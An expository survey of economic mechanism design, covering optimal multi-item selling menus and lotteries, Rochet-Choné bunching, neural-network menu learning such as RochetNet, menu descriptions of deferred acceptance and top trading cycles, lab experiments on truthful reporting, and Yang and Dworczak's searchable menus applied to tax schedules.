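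If each good has finitely many possible values, a computer can find the best menu by linear programming. But the program grows with the number of buyer types, and ten goods with ten values each give ten billion types. Liu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values*, prove that finding the best mechanism for a single buyer is #P-hard, even if the values of all the goods are independent and have the same distribution. This means that a fast general method would also give a fast way to count the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

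Two goods, each worth 1.50 or 2.50 euros with equal probability, illustrate the idea of the proof. Every buyer will pay 3 euros for the pair and three quarters will pay 4, so both prices earn 3 euros on average. If a few buyers instead have values in between, a price of 3 still attracts everyone, but which price is better depends on how many combinations of those values add up to at least 4. Counting these combinations is the hard part when there are many goods and many possible values. Liu and colleagues show that in their hard cases the best mechanism sells all the goods together at one of two known prices, so even a very short optimal menu can be hard to find.

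### Lotteries

With two goods, a lottery can raise revenue. Suppose Erika has three equally common types of customer, who value the lamp and the vase at (1, 0), (0, 2) and (3, 3) euros. The table lists what each type pays under three menus.

| Menu | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase for 2, both for 5 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 2.33 |
| Lamp for 1, vase for 2, both for 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2.33 |
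| Even chance of the lamp for 0.50, vase for 2, both for 5 | 0.50 | 2 | 5 | 2.50 |

A customer of type (3, 3) gains 1 euro by buying the vase for 2, so Erika can't charge him more than 5 for both goods. If she also sells the lamp for 1, he could gain 2 by buying it, so she has to lower the price of the pair to 4. She then loses as much on him as she earns from the lamp. If she instead sells a 50% chance of getting the lamp for 0.50, he would gain only 1 euro by buying it, the same as he gains from the pair at 5, so she doesn't have to lower any other price.

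No menu without lotteries earns more than 7 euros from the three types. If type (1, 0) pays anything, he gets the lamp for at most 1 euro, so type (3, 3) pays at most 4 and type (0, 2) at most 2. If type (1, 0) pays nothing, the other two pay at most 7 together, because each euro off the price of the vase also lowers what type (3, 3) will pay for both. In a comment that Curry and colleagues report, Sergiu Hart and Noam Nisan attribute the gain from lotteries to having more options. This fits the example, since without lotteries two goods allow only three options besides buying nothing.

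Lotteries can also be optimal when values are spread evenly. Gregory Pavlov (2011) solved the case of two goods whose values are uniform between c and c + 1. According to Rochet, the optimal menu for small positive c has four options: nothing, both goods, or either good for certain plus a chance a of getting the other. When c is 0.05, a is about 0.68, and the buyer pays about 0.82 for one good with a chance of the other, or 0.90 for both. This menu earns 0.6129, about a tenth of a percent more than the 0.6123 earned by selling only the pair at its best price.

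A delay can serve the same purpose as a lottery. Rochet and John Thanassoulis showed in 2019 that a seller of two products may do best by letting buyers choose between getting both now and getting one now and the other later. To an impatient buyer, the delayed product is worth only a fraction of what it would be worth now, just as a chance of getting it would be.

Other distributions require infinitely many options. Constantinos Daskalakis, Alan Deckelbaum and Christos Tzamos found examples with beta distributions, a family of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1. A menu with finitely many options gives a U made of flat pieces. Where the best U is curved, its slope changes continuously, and each slope corresponds to a different lottery.

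### When buyers value the goods more

With one good, higher buyer values can't reduce the seller's maximum revenue, because at least as many buyers accept any posted price. Hart and Philip Reny showed in 2015 that higher values can reduce it when there are several goods. Suppose Erika has three equally common types of customer, and each customer may choose one option from her menu.

| Type (lamp, vase) | Vase for 1 | Lamp for 4 | Both for 7 |
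|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (4, 1) | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| (6, 3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If indifferent customers choose the most expensive option, the three types pay 1, 4 and 7 euros, an average of 4. Suppose the vase becomes worth 1.50 to the middle type. He would then gain 0.50 from buying it, so he buys it instead of the lamp for 4. Erika could cut the lamp to 3.50 and the pair to 6.50, stop selling the vase alone, or sell only the pair for 5.50. Each of these menus earns 11 euros from the three types, and combining the truth-telling conditions shows that no menu earns more, even with lotteries. Her average revenue therefore falls to 3.67 because the middle type values the vase more.

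### Menu size

Hart and Nisan proposed to measure the complexity of a mechanism by its menu size, the number of options it offers. They used the fact that a menu with k options earns at most k times as much as selling all the goods as one bundle at the best price. A buyer takes an option with price p only if all the goods together are worth at least p to him, so the option can't earn more than a seller would by asking p for the whole bundle.

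Suppose there are ten goods and ten types of buyer. Type i wants only good i, which is worth 2ⁱ euros to him, and 1/2ⁱ of buyers are of this type. Averaged over all buyers, charging 2ⁱ euros for good i earns 1 euro from each type, or 10 euros in total. Selling all ten goods as a bundle at a single price earns less than 2 euros. The same limit applies to each option on a menu, so a menu must have at least six options to earn 10 euros.

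With two goods, only a few types can have wants that don't overlap, but lotteries that combine the goods in different proportions can partly separate many more. Hart and Nisan used this to show that, when the values of two goods are correlated, the best menu of any fixed size may earn only a tiny fraction of the maximum revenue. Their construction needs very large values. Dughmi and colleagues report that if every value lies between 1 and H, a menu for two goods can earn nearly the maximum revenue with a number of options polynomial in the logarithm of H.

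Dughmi and colleagues study a buyer who wants one of m items and whose values for them may be correlated. A menu with m options can always earn a share of the maximum revenue that is proportional to 1/log H. For some distributions of values, any mechanism that earns a larger share has a description exponentially long in m, whatever language is used to describe it.

Short menus also matter when a seller learns about buyers from a sample. In an example by Dughmi and colleagues, each of many items is worth 1 euro to a buyer with a small probability δ, 2 euros with a much smaller probability, and otherwise nothing. A price of 1 euro for every item earns almost 1 euro per buyer. But an optimal menu for a sample of buyers charges 2 euros for each item and offers, for 1 euro each, a lottery for every sampled buyer over exactly the items that buyer valued at 1. A new buyer values only a few of the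 items in each lottery, so he buys none of them, and revenue falls to about δ. Limiting the length of the menu prevents such overfitting.

Independent values are much easier to handle. Moshe Babaioff, Yannai Gonczarowski and Nisan proved in 2017 that, for any number of independent goods, a finite menu can earn any share of the maximum revenue below 100%. The number of options needed depends only on this share and the number of goods, even if the values have no upper limit, though their bound on it grows exponentially with the number of goods. Much shorter menus guarantee a smaller share. Earlier work by Babaioff and others had shown that the better of selling every good separately and selling all of them as one bundle earns at least a fixed fraction of the maximum.

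### Products of different quality

A carmaker decides not only whether to sell a car to a buyer but also how fast and how comfortable to make it. Rochet and Choné extended a 1978 model by Michael Mussa and Sherwin Rosen to products with several attributes. A buyer of type θ values a product with attributes q at θ·q, and the product costs the seller C(q). Her average profit is

E[θ·∇U(θ) − C(∇U(θ)) − U(θ)],

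which she maximises over convex, non-negative functions U.

With one attribute, a cost of q²/2 and types spread evenly between 1 and 2, a buyer of type θ gets quality 2θ − 2 and pays θ² − 1. A buyer of type 1.5, for example, gets quality 1 for 1.25, although quality 1.5 would create the most value. Every type gets a different product here. Bunching, where different types get the same product, occurs only if the distribution of types is irregular.

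With several attributes, bunching is normal, and in its simplest form some buyers get nothing. Rochet attributes the explanation to Mark Armstrong (1996). Suppose only the lowest type gains nothing, and the seller raises all her prices by 0.01. She earns 0.01 more from almost every buyer and loses only those who would have gained less than 0.01. With two attributes, these buyers are close to the lowest type in both, so their share is of the order of 0.01², or one in ten thousand. She therefore profits from raising prices until a noticeable share of buyers drops out.

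Rochet and Choné found another kind of bunching among buyers who do buy. Without the requirement that U be convex, the seller would face an obstacle problem, like finding the shape of a membrane stretched over an object. They showed that the solution is seldom convex, so usually no menu can produce it. Convexity then forces groups of types to share a product. The usual condition for the best product holds only on average over each group, and they developed a technique called sweeping to calculate these averages.

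Rochet and Choné applied their method to two attributes with types spread evenly over a square. In the solution they proposed, the lowest types buy nothing. Middle types with the same sum θ₁ + θ₂ get the same product, which has equal amounts of both attributes. Each of the highest types gets a product of its own. On a plot of the two attributes, the seller's products form a straight line attached to a square.

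Ivar Ekeland and Santiago Moreno-Bromberg found a mistake in this solution in 2010, when they solved a version of the problem with finitely many types. In their solution, the line widens into the rest of the product range along a smooth curve, so the plot looks more like a stingray. Buyers with high values still have more variety than those with low values. Guillaume Carlier, Xavier Dupuis, Rochet and Thanassoulis obtained the same shape with a faster algorithm in 2023. On a coarse grid of 25 types with values between 1 and 2, they found that all types with θ₁ + θ₂ = 2.5 share a product, as do all those with θ₁ + θ₂ = 3.

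McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The monopolist's free boundary problem in the plane*, studied how the solution changes when the values of both attributes lie between a and a + 1. When a is small, the only buyers bunched together are those who get nothing. As a increases, types on the same line segment start to get the same product. At first these segments point in various directions (targeted bunching). For larger a, some run at right angles to the diagonal of the square, as Rochet and Choné had proposed (blunt bunching). For a of at least 11/2 − √2, or about 4.09, they confirmed a complete solution that McCann and Zhang had proposed earlier.

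They also prove that every product bought by more than one type lies on the edge of the product range. Among the types with a product of their own, the second derivatives of U add up to 3, just as U″ is 2 in the example with one attribute. Their results for two attributes assume that the slopes of U vary continuously up to the edges of the square. Shibing Chen, Alessio Figalli and Yi Ru-Ya Zhang studied the regularity of U in this model in 2026. *On the Hausdorff dimension and singularities of the monopolist's free boundary curve* (2026) examines how irregular the border between bunched and unbunched types can be.

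### Learning a menu

Since a menu for one buyer is a list of lines or planes, a computer can also search for a good one by adjusting them directly. RochetNet, which Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, describe, is a neural network that calculates

U(θ) = max{0, α₁·θ − p₁, …, α_K·θ − p_K}.

RochetNet learns a menu in which each option k has a list α_k of the probabilities of getting each good and a price p_k. The buyer can also buy nothing, which gives a utility of zero. *Mode Connectivity in Auction Design* (2023) notes that a truthful mechanism may need an infinite menu. With enough options, though, RochetNet can come as close as needed to the best mechanism.

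Training draws random buyers from the distribution of types and changes the options a little at a time to raise revenue. If a buyer values a good at 0.60 and always takes his best option, his payment rises with the price up to 0.60 and then drops to zero. A method that uses only the effect of tiny price changes would raise the price without accounting for this drop. During training, RochetNet therefore has the buyer choose at random, with his chance of taking an option proportional to e raised to 1,000 times the utility it gives him. He then buys with probability 0.73 at a price of 0.599 and 0.27 at 0.601, so expected revenue falls smoothly as the price passes his value.

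After training, the network uses the exact maximum again and gives each buyer his best option, so the mechanism is exactly truthful regardless of how well the training went.

In *Optimal Auctions Through Deep Learning*, Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2021) used RochetNet to test the conjecture about the Straight-Jacket Auction. They trained menus with 1,000 options for up to ten goods with independent values between 0 and 1, and compared the revenue from about a billion simulated buyers. The table also gives the revenue from selling each good separately for 0.5.

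| Goods | Sold separately | Straight-Jacket Auction | RochetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.549187 | 0.549175 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.219507 | 1.219505 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 1.943239 | 1.943216 |
| 8 | 2.0 | 2.699307 | 2.699305 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.477781 | 3.477722 |

The learned menus earn almost exactly as much as the Straight-Jacket Auction, and Dütting and colleagues found that they also allocate the goods in nearly the same way. For seven to ten goods, where nobody had proved the auction optimal, this supports the conjecture that it is optimal but doesn't prove it, because the training could have missed a better menu. *Universal Representation of Generalized Convex Functions and their Gradients* (2025), which learns convex functions by another method, still calls it a conjecture that the auction is optimal for more than six goods. It also finds that revenue per good, which can't exceed a good's average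 value of 0.5, rises with the number of goods.

Shen, Tang and Zuo developed a similar network for one buyer, called MenuNet, at about the same time. It is unrelated to the later network of that name for school places. *GemNet* (2024) extends RochetNet to several bidders.

Learned menus can also help researchers find theorems. Dütting and colleagues considered a buyer whose values for a lamp and a vase are spread evenly over the triangle with corners (0, 1), (c, 1) and (0, 2). Nobody knew the optimal menu, so they trained RochetNet for several values of c and looked for a pattern. For c up to 1, the trained menus contained only the pair. For larger c, they also included the vase with a 1/c chance of the lamp at a price of 4/3, and the pair cost 1 + c/3. If c is 3, the vase with a one-in-three chance of the lamp costs 1.33 and the pair costs 2. Dütting and colleagues then used duality to prove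 that these menus are optimal for every c.

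## Do people behave the same when shown the menu as when asked for a report?

By the taxation principle, an honest report to a truthful mechanism always gets the agent the best option on her menu. People who don't realise this may still lie. In the laboratory and in real admissions systems, many applicants misreport their preferences over schools, even though the mechanism is strategy-proof. Yannai Gonczarowski, Ori Heffetz and Clayton Thomas suggest in *Strategyproofness-Exposing Descriptions of Matching Mechanisms* that the usual explanations of these mechanisms may be part of the cause. They propose describing a mechanism to each participant as a choice from her own menu, without changing its results.

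### Two descriptions of the same rule

Their main example is deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962. The rule is used to place newly qualified doctors in American hospitals. Each school ranks the pupils in a fixed priority order, and each pupil applies to her favourite school. A school provisionally keeps its highest-priority applicant and rejects the others, who then apply to their next choice. When there are no more applications to make, the provisional places become final.

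Suppose three pupils apply to three schools with one place each. West would take anybody, and the table gives the other orders.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's preferences | North | South | West |
| Ben's preferences | South | North | West |
| Peter's preferences | North | South | West |
| North's priorities | Ben | Peter | Anna |
| South's priorities | Anna | Peter | Ben |

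Anna and Peter apply to North, and Ben applies to South. North keeps Peter, so Anna applies to South. South keeps Anna, so Ben applies to North. North now keeps Ben and rejects Peter. South also rejects him, and he ends up at West. Peter's application to North set off the chain that lost him his place there, so he may wonder whether he should have ranked South first. He would still have ended up at West, but he can't easily see this from the procedure, and the general proof is technical.

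The menu description has two steps. In the first, the organiser leaves Peter out and lets the schools make offers in order of priority, while each pupil keeps the best offer so far. North ends up with Ben, South with Anna and West with nobody. Peter's menu contains every school that ranks him above the pupil it ended up with, or that still has a free place, which here is only West. In the second step, Peter gets the school on his menu that he ranked highest. His ranking can't affect the menu, and an honest ranking gets him the best school on it, so he has no reason to lie. If North gave Peter the highest priority, his menu would contain North and West, and he would get North.

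The schools have to make the offers in the first step. If the pupils applied instead, Anna would get North and Ben would get South. Both schools rank Peter higher, so he would wrongly conclude that he could have either.

To prove the description correct, suppose that Peter lists a single school, say North. Since deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, North is on his menu exactly when he gets it with this list. If North were on his menu but he did not get it with this list, a pupil who wanted only North could gain by submitting another ranking.

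Whether Peter gets a place doesn't depend on who makes the offers. Both versions give a stable result, meaning that no pupil and school would both prefer each other to what they have, and all stable results leave the same pupils without a place. When the schools make the offers, the process runs as if Peter were absent until North makes him an offer. North works down its priority list, so it makes Peter an offer exactly when it would otherwise end up with nobody or with a pupil it ranks below him.

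The menu description also makes it harder to see that two pupils can't get the same place, which is obvious in the traditional description. Each pupil needs a separate calculation, and the places in it are hypothetical. If North gives Peter the highest priority, Ben gets North in Peter's calculation but West in reality. Someone who sees only the separate calculations has to trust that no two pupils get the same place.

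Another strategy-proof rule, top trading cycles, avoids this trade-off. Every pupil points to her favourite remaining school, and every school points to the remaining pupil with the highest priority. Some of these pointers must form a loop. Each pupil in a loop gets the school she points to, and both are removed. The process then repeats. The organiser can settle the loops in any order without changing the result.

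The organiser can therefore first settle every loop that doesn't include Peter. Any remaining chain of pointers then leads to Peter, because otherwise it would form a loop without him. Whichever remaining school he chooses completes a loop, so those schools are his menu. After he chooses, the organiser settles the other loops, and the same procedure determines everybody's place.

Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas prove that deferred acceptance has no similar description. The traditional procedure reads each pupil's ranking from the top and keeps track of one provisional matching, which for 1,000 pupils is a list of 1,000 places. A procedure that reads rankings the same way, but works out Peter's menu before using his ranking and then finds everybody's place, needs memory that grows with the square of the number of pupils. That is almost enough to store every pupil's complete ranking.

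### Understanding and behaviour

Gonczarowski and Heffetz (2024), with Guy Ishai and Thomas, tested descriptions of deferred acceptance in a laboratory experiment with five treatments. One explained the traditional procedure and another the menu description. A third summarized the menu description without explaining how to calculate the menu. A fourth explained strategy-proofness in words based on the textbook definition, and a fifth gave no information about the mechanism or its strategy-proofness.

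Many participants learned to calculate the results from either full description, although the menu version was harder. This didn't mean they understood strategy-proofness, and the two groups did about equally well on questions about it. The menu summary worked significantly better than every other treatment.

The effects on behaviour were small on average, but participants whose understanding of strategy-proofness was above a certain level ranked their options honestly at very high rates. Better explanations might therefore change behaviour if they brought more people above this level. However, the experiment didn't randomly assign participants' level of understanding, and people who do well on questions testing it may also rank more carefully.

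In *Strategy-Proofness Made Simpler* (2025), Pavel Katuščák and Thomas Kittsteiner did increase truthful reporting by telling participants in top trading cycles that the others' reports determine which positions are feasible for them, and that they get the feasible position they rank highest. The increase was larger among participants who were better with numbers. One can find the feasible positions by running the ordinary procedure once for each position, as if the participant had listed only that one. This is cumbersome, but it works for any strategy-proof matching rule.

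Most participants in such experiments are students, but parents usually choose schools. *Experimental School Choice with Parents* (2026) found nearly identical rates of truthful reporting in the two groups. Both misreported often, even under deferred acceptance and after passing a quiz on how the mechanism works. But misreports with consequences were significantly rarer under deferred acceptance than under the mechanisms that aren't strategy-proof. Many misreports are harmless because they concern schools that aren't on the applicant's menu. In the example with three pupils, Peter gets West whether he puts North or South first, so counting his lie as a failure would overstate its harm.

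### Choosing directly from a menu

A designer can also let people choose from a menu instead of asking them for a ranking. For example, pupils can take turns picking a school. Shengwu Li found in 2017 that untruthful play fell from 36% to 7% when participants picked in turn instead of submitting rankings in advance.

Li attributed such differences to how hard it is to recognise the best strategy. Suppose a lamp is worth 10 euros to Peter. In a sealed second-price auction, a bid of 10 might lose, while a bid of 12 might win at a price of 3. To see that 12 is no better, he has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid. In an auction where the price rises until one bidder remains, he only has to decide whether to stay in. At a price of 7, leaving gives him nothing, and staying until the price reaches 10 can't give him less. Li calls a mechanism obviously strategy-proof if, wherever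 the honest strategy and another strategy first diverge, the worst possible result of the honest one is at least as good as the best possible result of the other.

Part of this advantage may come from how the auction is explained. Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch found that describing a sealed auction as one with a rising price can also help people see that bidding honestly is best.

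Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles have no obviously strategy-proof version, except under special priorities. In *Pick-an-object Mechanisms*, Bó and Hakimov (2020) therefore let participants pick from menus but allow the mechanism to reject a choice later. In the school example, Peter would pick North, lose it when Ben applies there, and then choose from a smaller menu. Everyone ends up with the last school they picked. These menus differ from those in the taxation principle because a school on them may turn out to be unavailable. Honest picking is an equilibrium, but it needn't be a dominant strategy.

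Bó and Hakimov tested three versions of top trading cycles and of taking turns. Participants ranked the options, picked from menus with possible rejection, or used an obviously strategy-proof mechanism where one existed. They behaved most honestly in the obviously strategy-proof versions. Picking from menus led to more honesty than ranking under top trading cycles, but made no difference to honesty when participants took turns. Under both rules, picking from menus produced significantly more efficient results than ranking.

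In the obviously strategy-proof version of top trading cycles, participants followed the best strategy 93% of the time when it meant taking their favourite option, but only 56% of the time when it meant passing in the hope of a better option later. This suggests that an immediate choice from a menu is easier than one that requires foresight, even if both are obviously optimal in Li's sense.

Menus also spare applicants from ranking thousands of options, as university applicants in China and Brazil might otherwise have to do. The drawback is that menus take time. In the French system, which makes offers in stages, students have five days to answer at the start and one day near the end.

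### Menus that are easy to search

A menu helps only if people can find their best option on it, and the most profitable menus may be very long. In *Searchable Menus*, Yang and Dworczak (2026) study menus on which a simple search always works. Someone starts at any option, compares it with its neighbours and moves to a better one until no neighbour is better. They call a menu searchable if its options can be ordered so that, for every type, any option at least as good as its neighbours is a best option on the whole menu. They also require that an agent's best options, if there are several, be next to each other.

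Erika's menu offers nothing for 0, an even chance of the piano for 250 euros and the certain piano for 600. The first upgrade is worthwhile for buyers who value the piano at 500 or more, and the second for those who value it at 700 or more. The menu is searchable because anyone who wants the second upgrade also wants the first. If Erika charged 350 for the even chance, nobody would choose it, but it could keep a buyer from reaching the certain piano. A buyer who values the piano at 650 would lose 25 by moving from nothing to the even chance, so he would stay with nothing, although buying the certain piano would gain him 50.

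Yang and Dworczak's main theorem is that a finite menu is searchable if and only if, for any three consecutive options x, y and z, everyone who likes z at least as much as y also likes y at least as much as x, and everyone who strictly prefers z to y also strictly prefers y to x. An infinite menu must meet the same conditions for every finite selection of its options.

This is because an agent who gains from one step must then have gained from every earlier step. As he moves along the menu, his utility rises to a peak and then falls, so he can't get stuck at a lower peak. Under strict single crossing, any menu without useless options passes the test if its options are ordered by quantity.

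With several goods, a buyer who goes through the options one at a time can stop too early, even on a short menu. Suppose the menu lists nothing, a lamp for 4 euros, a vase for 5 and both for 7, in that order. A buyer who values the lamp at 1 and the vase at 6 would lose 3 by moving from nothing to the lamp, so he would stop before reaching the vase, which would gain him 1. Every other order would make some other buyer stop too early.

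The next menu works for every buyer.

| Type (lamp, vase) | Nothing, for 0 | Vase and an even chance of the lamp, for 3 | Both, for 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | −1.50 | −5 |
| (1, 6) | 0 | 3.50 | 0 |
| (10, 1) | 0 | 3 | 4 |

The second upgrade costs 4 euros and raises the chance of getting the lamp by 50 percentage points. A buyer who finds this worthwhile values a 50% chance of the lamp at 4 euros or more, so the first upgrade is worth its price of 3 euros to him even if he has no use for the vase.

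Yang and Dworczak prove that a seller whose goods have additive values always has a best searchable menu with no more priced options than goods. Each priced option on this menu gives at least as much of every good as the one before, and the last gives all the goods for certain. This holds for any distribution of types with full support, a density and finite averages. The seller may earn less than with an unrestricted menu, but higher buyer values can't reduce her maximum revenue, as they can with an unrestricted menu.

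Their definition excludes separate prices for the lamp and the vase, although a buyer could easily decide about each in turn, so they also consider buyers who search in several directions. If a buyer can add or drop one good at a time, and every combination of values is possible, the search is sure to find the best choice only if the price of both goods is the sum of their separate prices. On the discount menu, where the lamp costs 4, the vase 5 and both 7, a buyer who values the lamp at 3.50 and the vase at 4.50 would lose 0.50 by adding either one, so he buys nothing, although buying both would gain him 1.

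The test has a consequence for income taxes. Suppose a worker needs at least 70 cents to make up for the effort of earning another euro. The table shows how much the worker gains from different incomes under two tax schedules that change rates at 30,000 euros.

| Income | 20%, then 40% | 40%, then 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15,000 | 1,500 | −1,500 |
| 30,000 | 3,000 | −3,000 |
| 50,000 | 1,000 | −1,000 |
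| 80,000 | −2,000 | 2,000 |

With rising rates, the worker can increase income step by step until a further increase no longer helps, which happens at 30,000 euros. With falling rates, a worker who starts at zero would be worse off after any small increase, so they stay at zero, although earning 80,000 euros would be better.

Yang and Dworczak prove that if utility is concave in spending and income, every progressive tax schedule (one whose marginal rate never falls as income rises) is searchable. They also prove that if the population includes workers with every constant trade-off between spending and income, only progressive schedules are searchable, however the incomes are ordered. For a household that adjusts one salary at a time, the same reasoning leads to a separate progressive tax on each salary.

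Progressive schedules are generally not optimal in Mirrlees's model, where workers find their best income without difficulty. A government that adopts one to make the choice easier may therefore have to give up some of its other aims. Yang and Dworczak propose laboratory experiments to test whether searchable menus reduce mistakes and decision times enough to justify restricting the schedule in this way.
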